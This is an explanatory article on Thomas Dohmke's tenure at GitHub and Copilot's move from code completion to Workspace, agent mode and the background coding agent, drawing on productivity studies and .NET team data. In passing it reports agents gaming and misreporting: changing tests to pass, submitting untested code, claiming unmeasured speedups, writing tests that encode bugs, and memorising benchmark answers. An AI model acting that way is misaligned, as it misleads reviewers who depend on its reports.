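# Thomas Dohmke on autonomous coding agents, from Copilot Workspace to agent mode

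## Thomas Dohmke and GitHub Copilot before agents

Thomas Dohmke is a software developer and executive who ran GitHub, the dominant website for storing and collaborating on software, from November 2021 to 2025. GitHub's main new product in those years was Copilot, a programming assistant that runs on a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next). At first, Copilot completed programmers' lines of code. By the time Dohmke left, GitHub also offered agents, which are language models that work in a loop, using tools and choosing each next step based on the results. An agent can take a written task and return a finished change to a program. How much a person still checks and approves along the way has changed with each version of the product.

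### Career

Dohmke wrote insurance software and control systems for cars before turning to mobile apps. His app work led him to co-found HockeyApp in 2011 to solve problems that app developers kept running into, as he recalled in a message to staff that GitHub (2021) published. HockeyApp collected crash reports from phone apps and distributed test versions of them. Microsoft (2014) announced on 11 December 2014 that it had bought the company, and Dohmke moved to Microsoft with it.

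In Sequoia Capital's 2024 podcast interview *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot*, Dohmke credits a Microsoft colleague, Nat Friedman, with the idea of buying GitHub. Dohmke's job was to coordinate the legal, financial and engineering parts of the deal. Microsoft paid $7.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Names Dohmke CEO of Code-Sharing Platform GitHub* (2021). Dohmke moved to GitHub in 2018, became chief product officer, and succeeded Friedman as chief executive on 15 November 2021.

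On 11 August 2025 Dohmke announced that he was leaving to found another company, but would stay until the end of the year to help with the handover. Microsoft did not name a new chief executive, as the analyst firm RedMonk noted in *GitHub 2025* (2025). Dohmke's new company, Entire, makes tools for keeping track of what coding agents do. It launched on 10 February 2026 with $60 million from investors, according to Tech Stackups' *Two GitHub Alumni Are Rebuilding Developer Tools for the AI Era*.

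### A bug fix by hand

Copilot fits into a routine that most software teams already share. For example, a public library's lending program might charge a late fee for books returned on the day they are due. The program's code is kept in a repository, which also stores the history of its changes. A librarian files an issue there, a written report of a bug or a request for work. Someone on the team has to read it and decide whether the charge is a fault or intended, and who should deal with it.

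The developer who takes the issue opens a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main code unchanged for now. After some searching, the developer finds that the program charges a fee when today's date is on or after the due date, rather than only after it. The developer fixes this by deleting one character, then writes a test, a few lines that return an imaginary book on its due date and check that the fee is zero. The developer saves both edits as a commit, a labelled bundle of changes that anyone can later reverse.

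The developer then opens a pull request, which shows colleagues the proposed change so they can comment on it and approve it. This usually triggers the project's CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), the automated building, testing and deployment of code, which GitHub runs through its Actions service. If a test fails, the developer revises the code. If all the tests pass, the team knows that the program works in the cases someone thought to test, but it may still fail in others.

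So a second person reads the change. The reviewer might remember that the library's reminder emails use the same faulty comparison, in a file that no test covers, and ask for a repair there too. When the reviewer is satisfied, someone with the authority merges the branch, accepting it into the main code. Borrowers get the fix once the team puts out a release, a numbered version of the program. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes much the same sequence as the typical workflow. In this example, people decided that the issue deserved attention, worked out the repair, reviewed it and accepted it, using test results supplied by automation.

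### Code completion

In June 2020, OpenAI gave GitHub early access to GPT-3, and GitHub researcher Oege de Moor tried during a video call to get it to write code. Dohmke told Sequoia Capital that by August, a version tuned for programming could solve 92% of the coding exercises that GitHub's senior engineers had submitted. It succeeded on about 52% of functions taken from real open-source projects, where the tasks were less clearly specified.

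A tool that is wrong half the time on real code needs a setting where errors do little harm. In the conference talk *Copilots Everywhere*, Dohmke (2024) describes completion in the editor as "a way of getting around hallucinations", meaning a model's confident errors. People already expect autocomplete on phones and in email to guess badly, and they keep typing.

Copilot's first version, which went into preview in June 2021 and on general sale a year later, predicts what code is likely to come next as the developer types. The editor sends the model the code written so far in the file, along with material from other open tabs. The model's prediction, which might be the rest of a line or ten lines of a sorting routine, appears at the cursor as ghost text. It is added to the file only if the developer presses Tab, and typing something else dismisses it. In the library's program, a developer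 who types the comment "no fee on the due date" might get the correct comparison or the old mistake, since the model bases its predictions on the surrounding code. Accepted code still has to go through the pull request like any other.

Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023), in *Sea Change in Software Development*, analyzed usage records for 934,533 Copilot users and found that they accepted about 30% of its suggestions. The least experienced fifth, judged by earlier activity on GitHub, accepted 31.9%, compared with 26.2% for the most experienced fifth. Acceptance rose gradually with months of use.

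Dohmke and colleagues used the acceptance rate as a proxy for productivity, because developers who accept more suggestions also report getting more done, and they concluded that beginners benefit most. They may be right, but beginners could also accept more because they spot fewer mistakes, and the rate could rise over time because people read suggestions less carefully once the tool feels familiar. The rate alone can't distinguish these explanations. They acknowledged in a footnote that research into overreliance was still under way.

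### Copilot Chat and the meaning of the name

Dohmke introduced Copilot Chat in a GitHub post in March 2023. The tool added a chat window to the editor, with access to the code on screen and any error messages. A developer could select a fee calculation, ask in ordinary English why it charges people on the due date, and get an explanation, a proposed fix and a test for the fix. Chat was first released as a preview, and Demirer and colleagues date its arrival in the editor to September 2023.

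Chat shifted the developer's work somewhat from writing code to reading it. A completion is often a line or two that the developer was about to type anyway, whereas a chat answer may contain a whole function that takes an approach the developer had not considered. If the same model also wrote the test, the test may rest on the same misunderstanding as the function, so passing it is weak evidence that the function is correct. At this stage Chat only answered questions, and the developer chose which code to copy, ran it and dealt with whatever broke. Agent mode, in which the model edits files and runs commands itself, came in 2025.

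A GitHub developer called Alex chose the name "Copilot", by Dohmke's account partly because Friedman flew planes as a hobby. Dohmke took the name to mean that the developer was in command and the AI assisted. In McKinsey's *Thomas Dohmke on improving engineering experience using generative AI*, a September 2023 interview, he spoke of keeping developers "as the pilot in charge". At the 2024 conference he said GitHub was trying to build AI for engineers and did not want to build an AI engineer. The cockpit comparison is loose, since a human copilot can land the plane, while a completion tool could do nothing until someone pressed a key.

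But he was already stretching the term. In the Sequoia Capital interview he called copilots and agents "kind of like the same thing", and according to Sequoia's summary, he estimated that agents could handle 50% of software engineering tasks by 2025 and 90% by 2028. A developer who delegates 90% of tasks is in charge in a different sense from one who accepts or rejects each line of code.

### The 55% experiment

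The March 2023 post also included the claim that Copilot "helps developers code up to 55% faster", a figure that was repeated for years. It comes from a single experiment, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). A team from Microsoft, GitHub and MIT recruited 95 professional programmers through the freelancing site Upwork in May and June 2022, and randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Most participants were between 25 and 34 and lived in India or Pakistan, and they averaged six years' experience.

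Every participant had to write a simple HTTP server in JavaScript. An HTTP server is the program that answers a browser's request for a web page. This one only had to read a request as text and return the right response as text, so it didn't need a network connection. Participants received skeleton code and twelve tests, which ran automatically each time they uploaded their work. Timing ended when all twelve tests passed, and participants who finished faster earned more, from $20 up to $160.

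Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The estimate is imprecise because the groups were small, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%. "Up to" was an odd choice of words, because 55.8% was the average and nobody had measured a maximum. Dohmke also told McKinsey that the Copilot group had the higher success rate, 78% against 70%, but Peng and colleagues did not find that difference statistically significant.

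The bigger limitation is that participants did not have to interpret an issue or navigate a large existing codebase, and no colleague reviewed their code. Peng and colleagues did not examine code quality, though they note that it could fall if programmers pay less attention to what they accept. The experiment is decent evidence that completion speeds up writing a small, well-specified program that comes with tests, but it provides very little evidence about the other steps between issue and merge.

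Dohmke conceded much of this when McKinsey's interviewers asked how other companies could achieve the same 55% improvement. He said the number came from one case study of one task, and that for the time being an improvement of 5 to 10% was "still pretty good". According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), every later extension to a broader population has found a smaller gain than GitHub's. Cui and colleagues ran the largest peer-reviewed field experiment, in three organisations, and found a gain about half as large as GitHub's.

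### Writing code and releasing it

Mert Demirer, an MIT economist who worked on the 2022 experiment, later studied what that experiment could not measure. Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal usage data to follow more than 100,000 developers. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, so that unrecorded AI use would not distort the comparison. They measured output at successive stages, from lines of code to releases. The figures below are for roughly five to seven months after adoption.

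| Change in output | Completion alone | Completion and agents together |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | about +150% |
| Releases | +10% | about +30% |

The gain shrinks from top to bottom in both columns. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work in the later stages, chiefly reviewing pull requests and releasing software. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one makes up for a shortage of the other. They estimate σ at 0.25, which means that plentiful code mostly can't make up for scarce reviewing. It largely could if σ were above 1.

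The model also implies a limit on the gains from faster coding. If human effort stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of code multiplies the next stage's output by at most (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)), where θ is the percentage rise in that output when the supply of code goes up by 1%. If θ is one half, a value chosen purely for illustration, the limit is 1.26, or a 26% increase in output.

These figures likely overstate the tools' effect, because developers chose to adopt them, and people tend to pick up a new tool when they are about to be busy. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a packaging tool with no AI in it, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits, which they treat as an upper bound on this bias. Subtracting that much still leaves a large gain from agents, but a much smaller one from completion, which was estimated at 36%. The field experiment by Cui and colleagues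 offers some independent support for a gain from completion, which it put at about 26%. Demirer and colleagues' data also cover only public repositories and contain no direct measure of software quality. Releases lag behind coding, so a window of about seven months may miss some of them.

The drop between commits and releases is probably too large for these problems to explain fully. In the model, a stage's ceiling disappears only when AI output at that stage needs no human review. Code completion never came near that point, because it sped up typing and left every later stage to people.

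## Copilot Workspace and agent mode: agents that work beside the developer

Copilot Workspace started from a GitHub issue instead of the developer's cursor. Dohmke announced it on 29 April 2024 in a post on GitHub's blog, as a technical preview with a waiting list. It ran in a web browser and turned a written task into a specification, a plan and finally a code change. The developer had to press one button before it wrote the plan and another before it wrote the code.

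### One issue in Copilot Workspace

To fix the library's late fee, a developer would open the librarian's issue and press "Open in Workspace". A language model reads the issue and its comments and condenses them into a question about the code, such as "On which day does the program start charging a late fee?" If the question is wrong, the developer can correct it or stop there, according to the *Copilot Workspace User Manual* from GitHub Next, the research group that built the tool. Workspace then picks out the files that seem relevant and works through the stages below, which are shown with invented late-fee entries.

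| Stage | Late-fee example | What the developer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The issue and its comments | The wording, without altering the original issue |
| Current specification | "A fee applies on or after the due date" | Any line, or regenerate the list |
| Proposed specification | "A fee applies only after the due date" | Any line, or regenerate the list |
| Plan | Fee file: correct the comparison. Test file: add a test for the due date | The instructions and the list of files |
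| Code changes | Old and new versions of both files | The code itself, or the instructions for one file |

None of this code has run yet, so the developer can open a terminal connected to a computer in the cloud, build the program and run its tests. If everything works, the developer finishes by opening a pull request under their own name, with a link to a read-only copy of the session so that reviewers can see how the change was made. A developer with the right permissions could also skip the pull request and send the change straight to the current branch.

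The model writes each stage from the one before, so an early mistake carries into the later stages. Suppose it misreads the complaint as a request for a day's grace. The proposed specification would have fees start two days after the due date, and the plan and the new test would follow that rule. All the tests might pass, but the library would lose a day of fees. A mistake caught early takes little work to fix, because Workspace regenerates everything after the specification when it is corrected.

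Omissions are harder to notice. If the file search misses the reminder emails, which contain the same faulty comparison, they won't appear in the specification, the plan or the code. The developer can look at the list of files the model used and name any that are missing, but must already know that the emails matter.

GitHub Next included so many steps because a change across several files takes longer to check than a completion and is more likely to contain an error. *Copilot Workspace*, GitHub Next's web page for the project, argues that correcting the specification and plan gives the model better information and also prepares the developer to review the code, who then knows which changes to expect and where. But those expectations come partly from the model, so a developer working from a plan that leaves out the emails has no particular reason to look for them.

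The design grew out of SpecLang, an earlier GitHub Next experiment in which programmers would maintain a specification in ordinary language and a model would turn it into code. The team wondered whether the code would stay stable each time someone edited the specification, so it tried the reverse, in which developers keep the code and discard the specification after using it.

### Dohmke's case for Workspace

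Dohmke argued that the greatest barrier in programming is nearly always getting started. In his 2024 conference talk, he gave the example of a developer who has just joined a project, or come back from vacation, and has to work out which of a thousand or more files controls some behavior. Workspace would help the developer find the right files and learn about the code along the way.

In the announcement, Dohmke also predicted who would write software and how. Professionals would spend less time on boilerplate, the routine code that most programs need, and would increasingly work as "systems thinkers". People without training would describe what they wanted in ordinary language. GitHub had passed 100 million developers in early 2023, and Dohmke predicted a "near future" in which a billion people on GitHub would control a machine as easily as they ride a bicycle. He repeated the prediction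 of a billion developers in April 2025. Neither post gave a date or defined "developer", so the forecast is hard to test.

He expected demand for professional developers to grow too, because they were already scarce and falling behind on maintaining old systems. But if each developer gets twice as much done, employment rises only when demand for software more than doubles. The maintenance backlog makes that plausible, but Dohmke did not estimate its size.

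There is also some tension between the prospect of a billion new developers and GitHub Next's advice that users should always review and understand the code they propose. Someone with no training can check a sentence about when late fees start, but checking the code still takes someone who can read it. Workspace therefore opened up the early stages of the work more than the final review. Dohmke recalled that some of the earliest feedback came from a program or product manager, who was pleased to see what a feature request would involve in the code.

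### Early users and the end of the preview

Austin Henley posted a review, *How I would redesign Copilot Workspace*, on launch day. Henley, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and had previously worked with the GitHub Next team, found that the plans were usually good but the code was often bad. Henley would have used the code from only 2 of 12 sessions, both on very simple tasks. In four of the last five sessions, Workspace completely ignored the specification, even for jobs as small as adding a comment. One-line changes took more than five minutes.

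According to the manual, the delay occurred because Workspace rewrote each file it changed from beginning to end. Deleting one character from the fee calculation therefore meant generating the whole file again. The model sometimes left out parts of the original, and the manual advised users to copy them back by hand.

Other early users had a similar experience, according to *Coding Assistance Start to Finish*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. They found Workspace best at straightforward, well-defined problems, weaker on complex ones, and slower than simpler assistants. They also found some choices hard to undo later, despite all the editing it allowed. Every's *The Next Big Programming Language Is English* (2024), written after 24 hours with the tool, was more enthusiastic and called this kind of product the future of programming.

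Henley's main objection would apply even if Workspace were fast and accurate. Developers build a mental model of a program by digging through its code, and Workspace skipped that step and gave them a result to review. Dohmke expected people to learn the codebase by using Workspace, but Henley thought they would learn less. Twelve sessions by one person can't settle this, but if Henley is right, people become worse reviewers as the tool does more of the work.

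On 30 December 2024, GitHub (2024) opened the Workspace preview to all paying Copilot customers. GitHub Next's *Copilot Workspace Sunset* (2025) announced that the preview would end on 30 May 2025. It pointed users to agent mode and the new background coding agent, but acknowledged that neither was an exact match. The notice presents Workspace as research that had served its purpose, since other products had adopted its techniques for handling large codebases.

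Many of the users who commented on the notice wanted Workspace back. One said the extra control had helped with more complex changes. Another had never got decent edits from it, "but the whole process of planning felt really good", which is close to Henley's verdict. The comments are poor evidence of how typical users felt, because people who reply to a closing notice are mostly those who will miss the product.

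### The loop in agent mode

Agent mode appeared on 6 February 2025 in the test edition of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. Dohmke introduced it in a GitHub post that also previewed Project Padawan, an agent that would work in the background. An existing feature, Copilot Edits, could change several files at once, but the developer had to choose the files and run the code afterward. In agent mode the model finds the files itself and proposes the commands to run.

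*Introducing GitHub Copilot agent mode (preview)* (Isidor Nikolic, 2025) explains how the loop works. The editor sends the model the developer's request, a summary of the project's structure, details about the computer, and descriptions of the available tools. The model can use these tools to search the project, read part of a file, edit a file, run a terminal command or collect error messages. The model chooses a tool, and the editor runs it and adds the result to the next prompt. This repeats until the model treats the task as finished.

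For the late fee, the model might search for "due date", read the lines that calculate the fee and correct the comparison. It would then propose a command to run the tests, and the developer would approve it. If an old test still requires a fee on the due date, that test fails, and the error message goes back to the model. The model then has to work out whether the new code or the old test is wrong, and it can make the test pass by changing either.

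This kind of loop is good at correcting mistakes that produce an error message. No test covers the file for the reminder emails, so the faulty comparison there produces no error message, and the agent could easily finish without fixing it.

Dohmke's post said agent mode can also infer tasks that the developer didn't request but that the main request needs in order to work. For example, a developer who asks for a web page listing overdue books may also need a new database query, an extra software package and a link in the menu. The developer no longer has to think of all these in advance, but the model now decides what is necessary, and it may reorganize the program's date handling to fix one fee. Workspace usually showed such extra work in the plan before any code existed, whereas in agent mode the developer may first see it as an edit or a proposed command.

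### Confirmation and undo

In the February preview, the developer had to approve every terminal command. The agent edited files directly, and the developer could undo its most recent edit. By March, according to a GitHub changelog, the developer could rewrite a proposed command before running it. The same update let agent mode run a project's build tasks automatically, unless the developer turned this off.

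In April, the rule expanded to require approval for every tool call except those to built-in, read-only tools, as Nikolic (2025) explained in *Agent mode*. Agent mode had just gained support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a model to outside tools such as databases, web browsers and GitHub. This made approval more important, because undoing an edit restores a file but can't unsend a message or bring back a deleted database record.

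The April version also let developers approve a tool for the current session, the whole workspace or all future calls, so they didn't have to approve each call separately. For people who wanted no interruptions, Nikolic suggested running the agent in a container, an environment partly isolated from the rest of the computer, but warned that the agent could still send changes to a remote repository if they allowed it. The post promises developers "full control" and ends with "Happy vibe coding". Vibe coding means building software by prompting a model without reading much of what it writes.

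### The benchmark score

In a post published on 4 April, Dohmke announced that agent mode would reach all VS Code users over the following weeks (GitHub, 2025). He also reported that agent mode, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 56.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems taken from real issues in open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a change without seeing the tests. It passes if the change fixes the issue and breaks nothing else that the tests cover.

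Scores have since risen well above 56%. The best was 80.9% when OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0% that June, according to Agentpedia's summary of Anthropic's own report. The benchmark no longer distinguishes well between leading models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not consistently solve. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had serious faults. Some tests required a function name that the issue never mentioned, and others checked for features it had not requested.

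OpenAI considered 82 of the problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. A model that failed all of them would score at most 83.6%, so a model that scores 95% must have passed at least 57 of them. Models probably pass some of these from memory, since every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce original fixes or details of the problem texts for certain tasks. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found far less evidence of this, so memorization is a much weaker explanation for Claude Fable 5's score of 80.0% there.

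Even in 2025 the score was a poor measure of agent mode as people used it, because the benchmark has no developer who rejects a command or undoes an edit. The VS Code team's experience was more informative. The team owns more than 200 repositories, and Nikolic reported in February that agent mode excelled in the smaller ones. Restructuring code across many files in a large project, such as VS Code, was still hard for any agent at the time.

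### An editable plan compared with a supervised loop

A Workspace user does much of the checking before any code exists, when correcting a misunderstanding may take one edited line. An agent mode user checks during and after the work, with real code and test results to look at. A plan can't anticipate everything that will go wrong when a program runs, which is probably one reason GitHub favored the loop in its later tools. Workspace was already moving that way in October 2024, when it gained a button that suggested a repair for a failed build or test. The developer still had to press the button, accept the repair and run the command again, steps that agent mode links together.

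In Workspace, the developer reviews the plan to decide whether it describes the right change, while a confirmation in agent mode is mostly about whether an action is safe. A developer who approves the command that runs the library's tests has agreed that running them will do no harm, but has not yet judged whether the fee is right. If the prompts come often, people may start to click through them, and a permanent approval removes them. The main check on the code is then the developer's decision to keep or undo each edit, possibly across a dozen files, with no earlier agreement about what those edits should achieve.

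Developers can restore some of that agreement. Nikolic suggested writing a specification file and giving it to the agent along with the request. This resembles the first stages of Workspace, but it is optional, and the developer has to write the file.

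## The coding agent: from an assigned issue to a pull request

With the coding agent, a developer assigns an issue to Copilot, which works on it in the background and returns a pull request. The developer no longer has to be present during the work. Dohmke previewed the tool in February 2025 as Project Padawan, named after the apprentices in *Star Wars*, and launched it on 19 May. GitHub later renamed it Copilot cloud agent.

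### One run of the agent

To hand over the library's late-fee task, a developer opens the librarian's issue on GitHub's website or phone app and assigns it to Copilot, as they would to a colleague. According to Dohmke's launch post for GitHub, the agent then puts an eyes emoji on the issue to show that it has started. It uses GitHub Actions to boot a virtual machine, a temporary computer that exists only as software on a server. It then clones (copies) the repository onto the machine and sets up the tools the project needs.

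The agent uses retrieval-augmented generation to find the code it needs. GitHub's code search picks out passages that seem relevant, and these go into the model's prompt. The agent also reads any screenshots in the issue, the discussion below it, and a file of custom instructions in which the team can explain how to build and test the project. For the late fee, the search should find the fee calculation but, as in Workspace, could miss the reminder emails.

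From there the agent edits files and runs tests in a loop, as agent mode does, but nobody has to approve each command. It pushes its commits to a draft pull request, one marked as unfinished, and a session log shows the model's reasoning and the checks it ran. When the agent is done, it tags the developer for review. If the reviewer comments that the reminder emails contain the same mistake, the agent responds by pushing another commit. This can continue until someone merges or closes the pull request.

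Developers had to approve a specification and a plan in Workspace, but the coding agent requires neither approval. People decide that an issue is worth fixing and review the code at the end. The developer can follow the log while the agent works, but someone who delegated the task to save time has little reason to read it.

### Dohmke's claims and forecasts

In the February preview for GitHub, Dohmke wrote that Padawan would "produce fully tested pull requests", which made testing the agent's job. By the launch in May, the claim was that the agent "excels at low-to-medium complexity tasks in well-tested codebases", which depends on the team having already written good tests. The later claim is more realistic, because a model's tests of its own code can prove so little.

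The bolder forecast, that agents could handle 50% of software engineering tasks by 2025 and 90% by 2028, comes from the summary on Sequoia Capital's interview page, not from the transcript, where Dohmke was almost certainly predicting benchmark scores. In a closing round of one-word answers, an interviewer asked when "we" would pass the 50% threshold for SWE-agent, and he answered 2025. For 90% he said 2028, then immediately called that answer too pessimistic. SWE-agent is a research agent tested on SWE-bench, and the interviewer mentioned Dohmke's hints about progress on that benchmark in the introduction.

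It did well as a prediction about scores. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had passed 50% by April 2025 and 90% by June 2026, so 2028 was indeed too pessimistic. The comparison is inexact because Verified is a screened subset of the original benchmark.

The 50% figure looks too high as a prediction of the agent's share of real work on at least one large project. Microsoft engineer Stephen Toub studied the agent's first ten months in dotnet/runtime, the repository for the core of Microsoft's .NET programming platform. The agent opened 22.2% of the pull requests that came from Microsoft. Toub notes that this overstates its share of the work, since its tasks tended to be more limited than those people kept for themselves. But the 22.2% figure also leaves out agents that developers ran on their own computers. The agent wrote a much larger share of Toub's own pull requests there, 77% between October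 2025 and March 2026.

Dohmke also told Sequoia about a forecast he made in June 2022, when Copilot was writing 40% of the code in files where developers had enabled it. He predicted that this share would reach 80% within five years, by June 2027.

### Early use and the failures of May 2025

GitHub's staff had used the agent for nearly three months before the launch. On launch day the agent's product lead, posting on the forum Hacker News as timrogers, wrote that about 400 employees had tried it in more than 300 repositories and had merged almost 1,000 of its pull requests. The agent was the fifth-largest contributor to its own codebase. GitHub later counted a million merged pull requests in five months. Both totals show heavy use, but neither comes with the number of attempts people rejected.

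A later GitHub post, *How Copilot helps build the GitHub platform*, describes how engineers used the agent over one month in the company's main repository. They gave it many chores, such as correcting 161 typos across 100 files and removing old feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off), as well as harder jobs, such as fixing a fault that made uploading code take about 15 minutes. GitHub acknowledges that Copilot's merge rate is lower than that of human contributors, but doesn't give the rate. It argues that even a rejected attempt saves people from starting with nothing.

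Microsoft had some early successes too. LeadDev reported one in which a change to a product had made its documentation out of date. The agent found the three files that needed updating and opened a pull request, which the original developer reviewed and the documentation's owner merged.

The .NET team had a much worse start, and in public. It turned the agent on in dotnet/runtime on launch day without writing any instructions for it. The team also didn't know that the agent's default firewall would block the packages needed to build the project, so the agent proposed code it could neither compile nor test. People on Hacker News and Reddit mocked the results. Pull request #115762, an attempt to add a way to look up the Unicode version on iOS, drew more than a hundred comments, many of them hostile, before the conversation had to be locked.

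Toub blames the team's preparation and compares the agent to a new developer who was given no tools to build or test anything. This is partly fair, but a new developer who couldn't build the project would normally say so before submitting a change. The agent submitted its changes anyway, three months after Dohmke promised fully tested pull requests.

### Ten months in dotnet/runtime

Toub's data run from 19 May 2025 to 22 March 2026. The repository has about 14 million lines, and a mistake in it can affect millions of developers and their customers. A maintainer explicitly requested each of the agent's 878 pull requests.

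| Who wrote the pull request | Opened | Merged | Closed | Still open | Merged, of those decided | Merged, of all opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 878 | 535 | 253 | 90 | 67.9% | 60.9% |
| Microsoft staff | 3,082 | 2,556 | 377 | 149 | 87.1% | 82.9% |
| Outside contributors | 1,411 | 1,029 | 262 | 120 | 79.7% | 72.9% |

Toub's headline rate of 67.9% (535 of 788) excludes pull requests that were still open. Including them lowers the rate to 60.9%. The agent trails Microsoft's staff by about 20 percentage points either way, but Toub warns against treating the comparison as fair. The team gave the agent mostly limited tasks and kept work that needed more judgment, so the agent's success rate partly reflects how well the team chose those tasks.

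In May 2025, the team merged 41.7% of the agent's decided pull requests. The rate rose to 69.2% in June, fell to about 60% from August to October, and was around 71% in the first months of 2026. Toub credits preparation more than better models, because the rate was 38.1% before the team first changed the agent's setup and 69% afterward. The quick rise in June supports this, although the 38.1% figure comes from a month with only 24 pull requests. Over the whole period, the models also improved and the team learned which tasks to assign, so the long-run gain has several possible causes.

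The agent succeeded most often at removing old code (84.7%) and writing tests (75.6%). Its success rate was just under 70% for both bug fixes and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), 64.5% for new features, and 54.5% for performance work. The agent sometimes claimed, without measuring, that a change doubled a program's speed, so the team now requires benchmark results. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found a similar pattern across many repositories, where people merged 61% of Copilot's documentation changes but only 27% of its performance changes.

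The agent is good at testing, and test code made up 65.7% of the lines it added in merged pull requests. But Toub found that it could write tests that treat an existing bug as correct. For example, if library software wrongly charges a fee on the due date, the agent could write a test that requires that fee.

The team reverted, or undid, 3 of the agent's 535 merged pull requests (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%), a difference too small to mean much. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports far higher rates across many repositories, 12.5% for Copilot and 11.5% for people, but also finds no statistically significant difference between them. Toub and Kraishan identified reverts differently, which probably explains much of the gap between their figures. Toub looked for pull requests that named the change they were reverting. Kraishan looked for revert messages among later commits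 to the same file, but those messages could refer to some other change.

### What "merged" and "closed" leave out

People added their own commits to 52% of the agent's merged pull requests, whereas only 10.3% of merged human pull requests contained commits from anyone but their author. Only 255 of the agent's pull requests, or 32% of those decided, were merged without human commits.

A pull request can also be useful when it is closed without being merged. In #120638, the agent made a parser for regular expressions (patterns used to match text) reject some odd syntax, as an issue had proposed. The agent had to change several tests to make them pass, and Toub realized from those edits that the old behavior was intentional. He closed both the pull request and the issue, and estimated that the attempt had saved several hours of investigation.

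Toub had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sort all 253 closed pull requests by cause. It attributed only 41 to a wrong approach. The largest group was 112 drafts that expired after 30 days without activity, which Toub blames on poor management of the backlog. Some were probably good changes that nobody got around to reading, but reviewers may have ignored others because they looked unpromising. The "abandoned" category doesn't distinguish between the two.

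### Two pull requests from one Saturday

In October 2025, Toub assigned more than 20 issues to the agent from a phone during a child's birthday party. Two of the resulting pull requests show how much the outcome depended on the task.

The issue behind #120619 described an intermittent failure in .NET's code for handling JSON, a common data format. Parts of a program running at the same time could interfere with each other. Toub suspected the cause and roughly knew the fix, and he put both in the prompt. The agent confirmed his suspicion, fixed the bug and added a test. Review took about ten minutes, mostly for two small cleanup suggestions, and the change was merged.

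For #120633, the agent had to make an internal function use BCrypt, Windows's built-in cryptography library. Its first version filled the code with conditions for different operating systems, and the agent split the code into separate files only after several rounds of comments. The agent ran on Linux and couldn't test the Windows version. The change also made some compiled programs larger, which needed further investigation. The pull request was closed after more than 20 commits.

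Toub had done much of the thinking for #120619 before the agent started. In #120633, the main difficulty was deciding how to organize the code across platforms, which nobody had done in advance. A reviewer had to supply the design through comments on a series of unsatisfactory versions. The question might have come up earlier with Workspace's editable plan, though the plan couldn't have revealed the increase in program size.

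The agent also tended to do only what the issue asked. In #123223 it correctly fixed a text-decoding bug, but the developer who had reported the bug later found other variations of it and had to open another pull request.

### Reviewing as the bottleneck

On 6 January 2026, Toub opened nine pull requests from a phone during a flight to Redmond. Toub wrote that "the bottleneck has moved" and estimated that each pull request needed 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so a few hours of giving instructions had created five to nine hours of work for colleagues. A week later, three were still open, partly because reviewers hadn't reached them despite Toub's repeated reminders. Seven of the nine were eventually merged.

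The agent's merged pull requests also drew more discussion, with a median of 10 comments compared with 7 for human ones, even though its tasks were more limited. Ten people wrote 61% of the comments on the agent's pull requests, and Toub worried about what would happen if they burned out. The load spread somewhat as the number of people reviewing the agent's work in a month rose from 12 in May 2025 to 80 in February 2026.

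Demirer and colleagues found the same bottleneck in their much larger data set. Toub sees three responses: open fewer pull requests, review them faster, or accept lower quality. He rules out lower quality and wants AI to speed up reviewing by summarizing changes and pointing people to the parts that need attention. That could save a lot of time, but reviewers may overlook whatever the model leaves out, which is also a risk with Workspace's plans.

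### Comparing merge rates between agents

The dotnet/runtime team is unusually strict and experienced, so its results may not apply elsewhere. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 489 popular Python repositories up to November 2025 and counted only pull requests that someone had merged or closed. Copilot's merge rate was 69.4% (874 of 1,259), close to its rate in dotnet/runtime. The rate for Codex, OpenAI's competing agent, was 90.0% (5,451 of 6,057).

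The difference looks far larger when the total includes open pull requests. In Kraishan's data, which end in July 2025, people had merged 43.0% of all Copilot's pull requests and 82.6% of those from Codex. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026), which draws on the same underlying collection, reports no recorded outcome for 42% of Copilot's pull requests, compared with 4% for OpenAI's tools. Much of Copilot's low merge rate therefore reflects drafts that nobody had yet merged or closed.

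Even among decided cases, the two agents' merge rates measure different things. LogicStar, which tracks agents' pull requests, points out that Copilot opens a draft without asking anyone, while Codex opens a pull request only after a person has approved the work. Suppose each agent attempts 100 tasks and produces 60 changes worth merging. Copilot opens 100 drafts, so its merge rate is 60%. If Codex's users privately discard 30 bad attempts, Codex opens only 70 pull requests, and its merge rate is 86%. Codex's higher rate therefore doesn't establish that it is the better agent, though it may be.

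A more recent merge rate for Copilot is higher. The tracker Amplifying found that people merged 68.2% of the 115,560 pull requests the agent opened on public GitHub between 10 August and 4 October 2026. The agent has probably improved since 2025, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because Amplifying's count also includes small personal projects, which Kraishan's count left out.

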